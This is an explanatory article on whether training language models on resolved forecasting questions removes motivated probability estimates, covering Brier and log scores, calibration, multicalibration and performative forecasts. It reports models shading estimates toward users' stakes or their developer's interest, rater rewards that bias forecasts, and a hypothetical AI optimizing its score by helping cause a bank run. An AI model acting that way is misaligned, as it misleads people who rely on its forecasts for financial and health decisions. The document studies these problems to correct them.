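# Training language models on resolved forecasting questions as a remedy for motivated probability estimates

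## Motivated probability estimates and forecasts scored against outcomes

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can estimate the probability of a future event, and people use these estimates to make decisions about money, health or work. The estimates do not always depend on the evidence alone. Suppose a user describes a young software company, asks how likely it is to survive another three years, and gets the answer 50%. A second user gives the same description, adds that she has just put her savings into the company, and gets 60%. The only difference between the two conversations is the second user's stake in the company's survival.

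An estimate that moves for such a reason is a motivated estimate. One possible remedy is to train the model on forecasting questions from the recent past, where the trainer can look up what happened and reward the forecasts that came closest. This can make forecasts better on average, but it is harder to determine whether it also removes the investor's extra ten points.

### Measuring the effect of a stake

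A *stake* is anything that the user, the model's developer or a cause gains or loses from the outcome or from the forecast itself. A *desirability effect* is a change in a stated probability caused by how welcome the outcome is, when the evidence is the same. A *framing effect* is a change caused by wording alone. For example, the chance that the company survives and the chance that it fails should add up to 100%, so a model that gives 60% for the first and 50% for the second shows a framing effect.

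Researchers measure these effects with *paired prompts*, which differ only in the stake or the wording. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble", a supposed excess of investment in AI companies, was to burst within five years. The user in the prompt was considering an investment in an AI company, and the researchers varied which one. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of a crash when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI, so the stake that seems to matter here is the developer's. In another task, the stake depends on the model's own estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promises to donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold in one prompt, and if it is below the threshold in the other.

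Here, "motivated" describes a pattern in a model's answers and implies nothing about its feelings or intentions. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) take the same position in *BASIL*, where they treat stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" that may or may not match anything inside the system. If a model states a probability of 0.7, then 0.95 after the user has only voiced an opinion, the shift can be measured whatever its cause. Betley and colleagues speak of a model's "values", but they infer these partly from its answers, and they caution that a model which favours its developer in one setting may not do so in another.

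Keeping the evidence the same is hard because a remark about a stake can itself be evidence. Someone who has invested her savings in a company may have read its accounts first. Atwell and colleagues therefore add a control in which an unnamed third party holds the opinion, and they count only the extra movement when the user holds it as deference to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for how far new evidence should move a belief, as the standard for whether a shift is justified. This standard settles the clear cases, but how much weight a model should give to a user's confidence or claimed expertise still depends partly on what role people want the model to play.

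Another problem is that almost any added remark can disturb a model's estimates. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, sixty days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of various returns on the next day. Adding a note that the user had about 10% of her savings in the company made the answers less coherent, meaning that the probabilities were less consistent with one another. But a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning also made them less coherent. Because coherence measures only consistency, the result doesn't show whether the note about savings raised or lowered the probabilities.

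In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of the shift by asking each model the bubble question a hundred times without any preamble and a hundred times for each of six companies the user might invest in, then comparing the averages. They score a shift as a fraction of the largest shift possible in that direction, so a fall from 40% to 30% scores a quarter. In earlier screening, they also tried a user who was selling short (betting on a fall). He would welcome a crash, yet every model lowered its estimate of a crash for him too. Some of the shift in the investor's case may therefore have little to do with what she hopes for, so a convincing test needs to include users who hope for opposite outcomes.

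Psychologists met the same difficulty with people. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* points out that when volunteers judge their own chances of illness or divorce, the experimenter controls neither how common the event is nor what each person knows about it, so volunteers can appear optimistic even if their wishes have no influence on their answers. The study addresses this by giving participants all the relevant information. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments on desire and prediction and found surprisingly little evidence that desire directly affects prediction. They also discuss how a desire might lower an expectation rather than raise it. Wishful thinking is therefore not well enough established in people to assume that models simply copied it from them.

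Because a shift can go either way, the measure has to keep its sign. *Signed bias* is error with its direction kept, so that optimism and pessimism do not count as the same thing. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, ask for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure, and compute

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A model that gives 60 and 50 has a Skew of +10, which is on the optimistic side, while one that gives 60 and 30 has a Skew of −10. But a model that answered 60 to every question would get +20 without favouring good news, so the researchers also report each half separately.

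The size of a shift also depends on the scale. A move from 50% to 55% is slight, while a move from 95% to 99% cuts the stated chance of the opposite outcome from 5% to 1%. *Pander Score* (2026), which tracks how far a model's stated confidence follows the view implied by the user's wording, therefore uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something is true and the probability that it isn't. On that scale, the first move is about 0.2 and the second about 1.65.

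### Resolved questions, scores and calibration

A *resolved question* is a forecasting question whose outcome the trainer knows and the model does not. One example, from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), is whether the Trump administration would announce by the end of February 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods. The model receives news published up to January 15 and states a probability, and later news settles the answer.

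The usual way to grade such a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule* because a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. It is *strictly proper* because any other report has a worse expected score. If an event has a true probability of 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while an inflated forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.22. Lower scores are better, so inflating the forecast by ten points worsens the expected score, but only by 0.01.

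The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The log score differs most from the Brier score when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives 99% to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its worst possible value of 1. The log score is −4.61, and it falls without limit as the forecast approaches 100%.

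*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. The standard measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers group forecasts into bins by stated probability, often ten, and find the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. For example, if a model makes 60 forecasts of 70%, of which 36 come true, and 40 forecasts of 20%, of which 10 come true, the observed frequencies are 60% and 25%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

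A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster that answered 28.5% to every question would have had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without indicating which events were more likely. Forecasters also need *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

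A more serious limitation here is that ECE ignores the sign of each gap. As Cho and Koshiyama note, an optimistic model, a pessimistic one, and one that is neither can all have the same ECE. Pooling can also hide errors entirely. Suppose a model gives each of 100 companies a 70% chance of survival, answering investors about 50 of them and people with no stake about the other 50. If 30 of the investors' companies and 40 of the others survive, the ECE is zero because 70 of the 100 survived. Yet the forecasts were on average ten points too high for investors and ten points too low for everyone else. Checking *group-wise calibration*, which requires calibration within each named group of questions, would reveal the error.

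### Why outcomes look like a cure

A language model first learns to predict text, and all later training is called *post-training*. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the trainer samples several answers to the same question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. Each answer, together with its reasoning, is a *rollout*. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) judges each rollout against the others on the same question. If four rollouts give the software company a 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% chance of survival, and the company fails, their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36. Lower is better and the average is 0.125, so the first three rollouts become more likely and the fourth less likely. A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was best, since 30% may have been the wiser estimate, but luck tends to cancel out over thousands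 of questions.

*Outcome training* is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that scores a model's forecasts against what happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward, and *AlphaBet* (2026) does the same with an added penalty for badly formatted answers. Labels take little effort to obtain because events resolve by themselves. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that proper scores reward probability estimation rather than raw confidence. A reward based only on whether an answer is right lacks that property, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious one. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), this is why such a reward can worsen calibration even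 while accuracy improves.

Outcome training is attractive here because its reward does not depend on human approval. Developers commonly train models on people's judgments of which answer is better, and people may prefer an answer that agrees with them. Phan and colleagues trace sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user, partly to this kind of reward. An investor may well rate a 60% estimate of a company's chance of survival above a 50% estimate, but her rating does not affect whether the company survives. In the 2026 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, the resolver determines the outcome without access to the forecast and does not judge which answer is better.

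### Two possible results

On the hopeful view, the investor's extra ten points are an ordinary forecasting error. They worsen the score whenever her remark carries no information about the company, so training that reduces error should eliminate the desirability effect.

The rival view is that training corrects the model's probabilities on average but leaves the motivated bias unchanged. The sample prompts that Turtel and colleagues print contain a question, dates, resolution criteria and news summaries, but no user with savings at risk, and a bias that doesn't appear during training can't lower the reward. Betley and colleagues add that a single rollout cannot reveal the bias, since an answer of 60% looks reasonable until it is compared with the answer to the neutral prompt. Massey and colleagues (2011) consider a similar possibility in people, that "experience may improve discrimination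 but leave optimism intact", because better information also gives people more material to justify the prediction they prefer.

The usual scores barely differ between training that removes the effect entirely and training that corrects only the average. Suppose 40% of companies like the one in the example survive, and half the users are investors. Before training, the model answers 50% to the neutral user and 60% to the investor, for an average Brier score of 0.265 and an ECE of 0.15. If training removes the effect entirely, the model answers 40% to both users and the Brier score falls to 0.24. If training corrects only the average, the model answers 35% to the neutral user and 45% to the investor. The Brier score is then 0.2425 and the ECE falls to 0.05, but the investor's estimate is still ten percentage points higher than the neutral user's. Distinguishing the two outcomes requires giving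 the same model paired prompts before and after training.

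## What scoring rules reward in theory, and when a bias survives them

A strictly proper scoring rule makes any bias costly in expectation, and for the Brier score a short calculation gives the exact cost. Let p be the true probability that the software company survives, and let r be the probability that the model reports. If the company survives, which happens with probability p, the score is (r − 1)². If it fails, the score is r². The expected score is therefore

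p(r − 1)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's uncertainty, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (r − p)² is the squared error of the report, which is zero only if r equals p. If the neutral estimate is correct, the investor's extra ten points therefore add 0.01 to the expected penalty.

The trainer sees outcomes but not the true probability p, so the trainer cannot tell from an average score how much of it comes from error. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a model with a Brier score of 0.15 may be reporting the best possible probabilities on hard questions or poor probabilities on easy ones.

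"True probability" here means the best estimate the available information allows. *AlphaBet*, which trains a model to search for news before it forecasts, distinguishes between the best forecast given everything published by a certain date and the best forecast given only the articles the model found. If the model has found three articles, the scoring rule favours the best estimate from those three, even if a fourth would have changed it.

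The log score also penalizes every bias, but the penalty depends on where on the probability scale the bias occurs. The expected penalty is 0.005 for reporting 55% when the true probability is 50%, and 0.033, more than six times as much, for reporting 6% when the true probability is 1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.0025 for both errors.

These formulas describe which report earns the best expected score, but training brings a model to that report only if several other conditions hold. Training must include enough prompts that mention a stake. The model must be able to represent the right answer, no other reward can favour a different answer, and the forecast must not influence the event. A bias can survive if any of these conditions fails.

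### Small and rare biases

The penalty for a bias is the square of its size, so small biases add little to the score. A bias of five percentage points adds 0.0025, whatever the true probability p. When p is 0.5, the uncertainty of the event adds 0.25, a hundred times as much.

The trainer has to detect this small difference from one outcome per question. Let y be 1 if the company survives and 0 if it fails. The slope of the negative Brier score is 2(y − r), which measures how strongly an outcome pulls the forecast up or down. The average pull is 2(p − r), which points towards the true probability. If p is 0.5 and the model reports 0.55, the average pull is −0.1, but each outcome pulls by either +0.9 or −1.1. This noise has a standard deviation of 1, ten times the size of the average pull. Averaging over 100 companies reduces the noise to 0.1, which is still as large as the average pull. The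 pull also weakens as the bias shrinks, so the last few percentage points of bias are the hardest to remove.

GRPO compares rollouts with one another, and the same noise affects those comparisons. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of surviving, and one rollout estimates 50% while a biased one estimates 55%. If the company survives, the biased rollout has the better Brier score, 0.2025 against 0.25, and training makes that rollout more likely. If the company fails, its score is worse, 0.3025 against 0.25. The biased rollout is therefore better by 0.0475 half the time and worse by 0.0525 the other half, an average disadvantage of 0.0025. Sampling more rollouts on the same company does little to reduce the noise because they all share one outcome, so reducing it requires more companies.

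A bias that appears in few prompts worsens the average score even less. If 1% of training prompts mention a stake and the model's estimates are ten percentage points too high on those, the average Brier score over all prompts worsens by 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so a trainer would see 0.2001 instead of 0.2000.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turn this relation into a general bound. They studied models that predict outcomes such as reoffending, and asked when ordinary training, with no special rule about fairness, produces forecasts that are calibrated within groups such as men and women. For squared error, they prove that

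calibration gap of a group ≤ 2√(excess loss ÷ group's share of the data).

The excess loss is the difference between the model's expected score and that of the best possible forecaster who also knows the group. In the example above, the excess loss is 0.0001 and the share of prompts that mention a stake is 0.01, so the bound allows a gap of up to 20 points. If the share were one half, the same excess loss would allow a gap of less than three points.

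This is good theoretical support for outcome training, because a model cannot come close to the best possible score while remaining badly biased on a common kind of prompt. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary training on a standard income data set and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that it came fairly close to calibration for many groups, even when the model was not directly told the group. But they also prove that the square root in the bound is unavoidable. In the worst case, four times as much data cuts the excess loss to a quarter but the group's calibration gap only to a half, so a model's overall score can be almost perfect well before the bias is gone.

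### Stakes that never occur in training

The bound is useless for a group that makes up none of the training data. Two models could give identical forecasts on every training question but differ when a user mentions that she has invested in a company, with one adding ten percentage points to its forecast and the other adding nothing. If no training prompt mentions an investment, both models receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either one, no matter how many more questions of the same kind are added.

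Which model emerges then depends on how what it has learned generalizes to new situations. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) caution in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that even when training sets the right incentives on its own examples, the resulting model may pursue a different objective on new ones.

Generalization could still help the trainer. News articles contain plenty of hopeful language, such as a chief executive's confidence in a new product, and a model that takes such language at face value will score badly. Training might therefore weaken a general habit of raising probabilities in response to hopeful text, and the investor's remark would lose its effect too. But training on human preferences may have taught the model to please users. If it does this only when a user expresses a wish, news articles may never trigger the behaviour,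 and outcome training would not change it.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary calibration carries over only partly to new material. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model gave an answer and its confidence that the answer was right, and the reward included a Brier score for the confidence. On questions of the same kind, the expected calibration error fell from 0.53 before training to 0.03 after it. On six other sets of questions, including mathematics, science and trivia, the average error fell by about half, from 0.40 to 0.21.

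These figures measure transfer to new subjects, not to new stakes. A remark about savings doesn't change the subject of the question, which might make transfer easier, but it does introduce a user who hopes for a particular outcome, and none of these tests included one.

### A second reward

Developers usually train models with several rewards, and one of the others may favour a particular answer. Suppose that raters like good news, so that the model earns an extra kr for reporting probability r of a welcome event, where k is a small positive number. The total reward is −(r − y)² + kr, and its expected value is

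−p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + kr.

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to r is −2(r − p) + k. Setting it to zero gives the best report, r = p + k/2, as long as this does not exceed 1. With k = 0.1, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting five percentage points above the true probability. For an unwelcome event, the extra reward would be −kr, and the best report would be five percentage points too low.

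At a value of 0.1, raising a forecast by ten points earns only an extra 0.01 from the raters. Even this weak incentive can outweigh the accuracy lost to a small bias. Moving from 50% to 55%, for example, earns 0.005 from the raters and worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025.

More data brings the model closer to p + k/2 rather than p, so it doesn't remove this kind of bias. If the trainer multiplies the Brier score by w, the bias falls to k/(2w), so a tenfold weight reduces a five-point bias to half a point. To remove the bias entirely, the trainer has to remove the incentive or balance it with an opposite one.

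A second reward does not bias the forecast if it is independent of the number the model reports. The formatting penalty in *AlphaBet* is zero for every valid answer, whatever probability it gives. Damani and colleagues add a reward for answering correctly, which depends on the answer but not on the stated confidence. For any given answer, the confidence that scores best is therefore still the true probability that the answer is right.

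Even so, an honest probability does not guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, and its total reward is correctness minus a scoring penalty. With the Brier score, the expected reward for that answer is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets zero. With the log score, the best answer's expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score, meaning one whose penalty cannot grow without limit.

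### A stake in the event and a stake in the forecast

The extra reward kr gives the model a stake in its forecast. Suppose instead that the model has a stake in the event, and earns an extra amount m if the company survives, whatever it predicted. This adds mp to its expected reward. Since mp does not depend on r, the best report is still p, and the model gains nothing by overstating the chance of survival.

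Statisticians studied the same question in people long before language models. The main result comes from *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), which examines three ways of paying an expert to reveal a probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. Under all three, the expert's best report equals her belief if her utility is linear in money, but can differ from it if her utility is not linear and she also has a stake in the event. Linear utility means that an extra dollar is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor.

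To see why, imagine that an investor with her savings in the company is also receiving small payments for accurate forecasts. She believes that the company has a 50% chance of survival. If it fails, she will be poor, and an extra dollar will be worth 1.5 times as much to her as it would if the company survived. She therefore cares more about scoring well when it fails. Under the Brier score, her best report is

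0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 40%.

A forecaster who hopes an event will happen reports a probability ten points lower than she believes, because she uses the forecast as a kind of insurance. Someone who saw only her report might take her for a pessimist.

In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) extended the analysis to all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse people, and ran an experiment. They examined the effects of larger payments, a financial stake in the event, and the chance to hedge the forecast with another action. They concluded that the resulting distortions are complex enough to cast doubt on whether scoring rules can recover honest beliefs in general.

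This problem mostly doesn't affect language models. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which corresponds to linear utility, and the reward doesn't include the user's savings. An equivalent distortion can still arise if training gives more weight to one outcome than to the other. *AlphaBet* shows that a common normalization step in GRPO can cause this.

### Forecasts that influence the outcome

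The argument that a stake in the event is harmless assumes, like almost all of the theory of scoring rules, that the forecast cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. But a widely read forecast that a company will fail may frighten away its customers and lenders. Researchers call forecasts that can affect the event *performative*.

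A forecast is performative when reporting it affects the probability of the event. If f(r) is that probability after the forecaster reports r, an honest forecast is a *fixed point*, where f(r) = r and the report is still correct after people react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where another report has a better expected score than the only fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the report affects the probability, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at 0% or 100%.

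A simple example shows why. Suppose that every ten points added to a forecast raise the company's chance of survival by two points, and that with a forecast of 20%, that chance is exactly 20%. The honest report of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the model reports 10% instead, the chance of survival falls to 18%. The report is now eight points too low, but the expected score improves to 0.154 because the outcome is more predictable.

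When the influence is a constant α, as in this example, where α = 0.2, the best report between 0% and 100% satisfies

r − f(r) = α(r − ½).

The distortion pushes forecasts away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%, regardless of which outcome anyone hopes for. A stake in the event now also affects the forecast. An extra reward of m for the company's survival adds αm/2 to the right-hand side, so with α = 0.2 and m = 0.5 it raises the report by five points relative to the true probability.

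Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a case with several fixed points. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula for the readers' reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so either extreme scores better than the middle. But the best report is 100%, which makes the actual probability of a run 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.054. An AI that optimized its expected score would therefore help to cause the run and also overstate its probability.

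It is unclear how large such errors might be in practice. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities. These are toy models, and their random reactions are little evidence of how much a real forecast influences a real company.

Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper rules can fail to deter manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for events with two outcomes, some rules make the error arbitrarily small. But these rules make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with them might forecast well near 67% and badly near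 50%. For events with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Resolved questions avoid the problem during training because the company has already survived or failed when the model makes its forecast, so the forecast cannot change the outcome. The danger returns if a developer keeps training a deployed system on its own published forecasts. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a training method that takes each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it should lead to honest fixed points under suitable assumptions. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO can instead reinforce any forecast that received a high score, including one that did so by changing the event.

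### Calibration without freedom from bias

Even if none of these problems arises and a trained model is perfectly calibrated, opposite errors may be cancelling out, as they did for the 100 companies in the earlier example. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability to each of 200 events. Users hope for 100 of these events, and 40 of those happen. Users fear the other 100, and 60 of those happen. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated because 100 of the 200 events happen, but they are too optimistic in both groups, by ten percentage points. They are too high for the events that users hope for and too low for the events that they fear.

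The Brier score does register the error. Forecasts of 50% always score 0.25. If the model had answered 40% for hoped-for events and 60% for feared ones, its average score would have been 0.24. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a general formula that accounts for the difference. It divides the expected score into three parts:

- the *calibration loss*, which comes from stated probabilities that differ from observed frequencies;
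- the *grouping loss*, which comes from giving the same probability to events whose true probabilities differ;
- the *irreducible loss*, which comes from the uncertainty of the events.

In the example, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.01 and the irreducible loss is 0.24. Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate grouping loss with a calibrated test that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. The group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. Grouping loss is hard to measure because it depends on true probabilities that nobody observes, but dividing the forecasts into subgroups gives a lower bound on it.

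The calibration result also depends on how the questions are worded. Suppose the trainer rewrites every question about a feared event to ask whether the event will be avoided. The model still answers 50%, but all 200 questions now ask about outcomes that users want, and only 80 of those outcomes occur. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.10, although the forecasts contain the same information and the Brier score is still 0.25. A trainer who wants to find a desirability effect should therefore word every question so that "yes" is the outcome users want, or measure calibration separately for hoped-for and feared events.

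There is a mathematical reason to expect training to produce calibration even when bias remains. Real models cannot represent every possible forecast, so they may never reach the true probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model still achieves a form of calibration if no smooth adjustment of its finished forecasts, such as lowering every 70% to 65%, would improve the score by much. They consider it plausible that well-trained neural networks meet this condition.

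But such an adjustment uses only the stated probability, so it must treat all forecasts of 50% alike, whether the user hopes for the event or fears it. In the example with 200 forecasts, no such adjustment would improve the score, so the model meets the condition but is still biased. For the same reason, a developer cannot fix the bias by recalibrating the model's outputs afterwards unless the recalibration also accounts for the user's stake.

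### Calibration within groups

The obvious remedy is to require calibration separately for events that users hope for and events that they fear. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) develops a general form of this requirement, called *multicalibration*. The trainer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. Broadly, the model is multicalibrated if, within every group, the cases to which it assigns the same probability have an average true probability within α of that value. With a tolerance of two percentage points, events assigned 50% would need an average true probability between 48% and 52%, both among hoped-for events and among feared ones.

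Their algorithm starts with any set of forecasts and looks for a group in which some stated probability is wrong by more than the tolerance. It corrects those forecasts and repeats the search until it finds no such group. In the example, it would lower the forecasts for hoped-for events to about 40% and raise those for feared events to about 60%. This also improves the Brier score, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is compatible with accuracy in general. For any chosen set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose expected squared error exceeds that of the most accurate one in the set by less than 6α, an amount that shrinks to zero with the tolerance.

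The method only protects groups that a program can identify from the information it has. It cannot protect a group defined by an unspoken hope, but a model cannot respond to such a hope either. Rare groups are more of a problem, because the data the algorithm needs grows quickly as the smallest group becomes rarer, though only slowly with the number of groups. By the algorithm's sample-size formula, making the smallest group ten times rarer requires about 32 times as much data.

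Calibration within groups still does not guarantee that two users get the same answer to the same question. Suppose half of all companies have a 20% chance of survival and half have a 60% chance. A model might give neutral users the correct figure for each company but give every investor 40%. It would be calibrated for both groups, yet mentioning an investment would lower the forecast for a strong company and raise it for a weak one, each by 20 points. Paired prompts reveal this if researchers check the shift on each question as well as the average shift, which is zero here.

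### When a stake is evidence

In real conversations, the right forecast for an investor may differ from the right forecast for someone else. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define the true probability as conditional on all the information available to the algorithm, and the user's remark about her savings is part of that information. Suppose 40% of the companies that neutral users ask about survive, but 45% of those that investors ask about do, because investors tend to study a company before they buy. If the model has no other way to tell the companies apart, 45% is the correct forecast for an investor. A forecast of 50% would then be five points too high for her, not the ten points suggested by the rate for neutral users. The correct forecast for investors could also be lower than for neutral users if investors are more likely to ask when they have started to worry.

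Outcome training on real users' questions would teach the model whatever connection exists between who asks a question and how it resolves. This is good for accuracy, but it means a difference between the average forecasts for investors and for other users does not prove bias. Liu and colleagues show more generally that when outcomes are more frequent in one group than in another, an accurate forecaster must give the groups different forecasts on average. Forcing the averages to be equal would introduce an error.

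Assigning the stake at random removes the ambiguity. If the trainer takes a resolved question about a company and flips a coin to decide whether the prompt mentions an investment, the mention is unrelated to whether the company survives. The best forecast is then the same with and without it, and any difference is an error. If the model's forecast for the investor is ten points higher than its forecast for the neutral user, the average penalty is smallest when the first is five points too high and the second is five points too low. That penalty is 0.0025, a quarter of the penalty for a ten-point error on every prompt. It is still more than zero, so with enough such prompts the training would favour removing the difference.

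A model trained this way would learn to ignore stakes, even when they carry information. If investors' companies survive 45% of the time and the model tells investors 40%, it loses an average of 0.0025 per question on their questions. A developer might accept that loss, particularly since an investor with good reasons for her confidence can include them in the prompt, where the model can assess them directly.

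## How language models are trained on resolved questions

Outcome training needs thousands of resolved questions, each presented to the model as if it were still unresolved. Trainers usually collect or write the questions, choose a date for each forecast, supply only news from before that date, sample several forecasts, score them against the outcome and adjust the model. How they carry out these steps determines which errors the reward can correct.

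### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Early work used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to copy examples. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how Halawi and colleagues (2024) did this with questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. Halawi and colleagues kept the written reasoning that led a model to a better Brier score than the crowd's, and trained the model to reproduce it.

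In a later method, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) sampled pairs of forecasts on the same question and ranked the two forecasts in each pair by how close they were to the outcome. They then applied *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which makes the model more likely to produce the better forecast and less likely to produce the worse one.

A ranking records which forecast was closer to the outcome, but not by how much. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% is closer than a forecast of 60% whenever the event happens, so it wins 60% of the comparisons even though it is the worse forecast. A forecast of 99% would usually beat one of 70% for the same reason.

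Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because the reward is the score itself, so a large error lowers the reward more than a small one. In their 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues compared several reinforcement learning methods, with DPO as a baseline. Trainers can also combine the approaches. In a side experiment, Chandak and colleagues first taught their model to copy 10,000 forecasts, with reasoning, from xAI's Grok-3-Mini, and then used reinforcement learning. A model trained this way may start with its teacher's biases.

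### Collecting and generating questions

Prediction markets are a convenient source of questions because each one comes with an opening date, a closing date and an official outcome. Turtel and colleagues collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and *AlphaBet* uses 1,028 Polymarket events, some with more than two possible outcomes. But people have to write these questions, which limits the supply. Bad reasoning also has about an even chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

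Chandak and colleagues therefore had language models write questions from 248,321 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions per article. Another discarded questions that the article did not clearly settle, chose the best of those that remained, and rewrote passages that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 candidate questions. For one of these questions, a model has to name the person who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025 and give its confidence in that name. To check the answer labels, the researchers gave a model the questions and their source articles, and its answers matched 95% of the labels.

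The same approach works for yes-or-no questions. For *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic generated about 10,000 questions on whether an event would occur before a given date. Thinking Machines, which offers tools for training models, published it as a guest post. For a second set of experiments, Turtel and colleagues added about 100,000 automatically generated questions to their Polymarket set.

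### Fixing a date and supplying earlier news

The forecast date determines how much the model can know. Turtel and colleagues drew one date at random for each question, between its opening and its scheduled close. *AlphaBet* uses three to ten dates for each event, so several forecasts made with different amounts of news are scored against the same outcome. Early dates are probably more useful for correcting motivated estimates, since news from the last few days often leaves little room for wishful thinking.

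Trainers supply the news in several ways. Turtel and colleagues put headlines from a search service into the prompt. Chandak and colleagues added a random number of passages from an archive, between zero and five, so that the model would learn to forecast with little evidence as well as with plenty. In Mantic's system, research agents gather the evidence before training begins, and the trained model only has to turn it into a forecast. The model describes several scenarios for when the event might happen, each with a weight and a spread of dates, and the system calculates the probability from these.

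In *AlphaBet*, the model does its own research by searching an archive cut off at the forecast date, reading articles and running calculations. A preference could therefore also affect the forecast through the search, if the model looks mainly for articles that support the answer a user wants. *AlphaBet* calls the resulting loss of accuracy an *information gap*, and the loss from misjudging the evidence the model found a *reporting gap*. The reward covers both because a one-sided search tends to produce a worse score. When every rollout starts from the same prepared articles, training can correct only the reporting gap.

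### Keeping later information out

*Leakage* occurs when a forecast draws on information from after the forecast date. A model that can read the answer in its prompt gets an excellent score without weighing any evidence. It would also be unlikely to give an investor a different answer, so the reward would not correct how it answers her when the outcome is uncertain.

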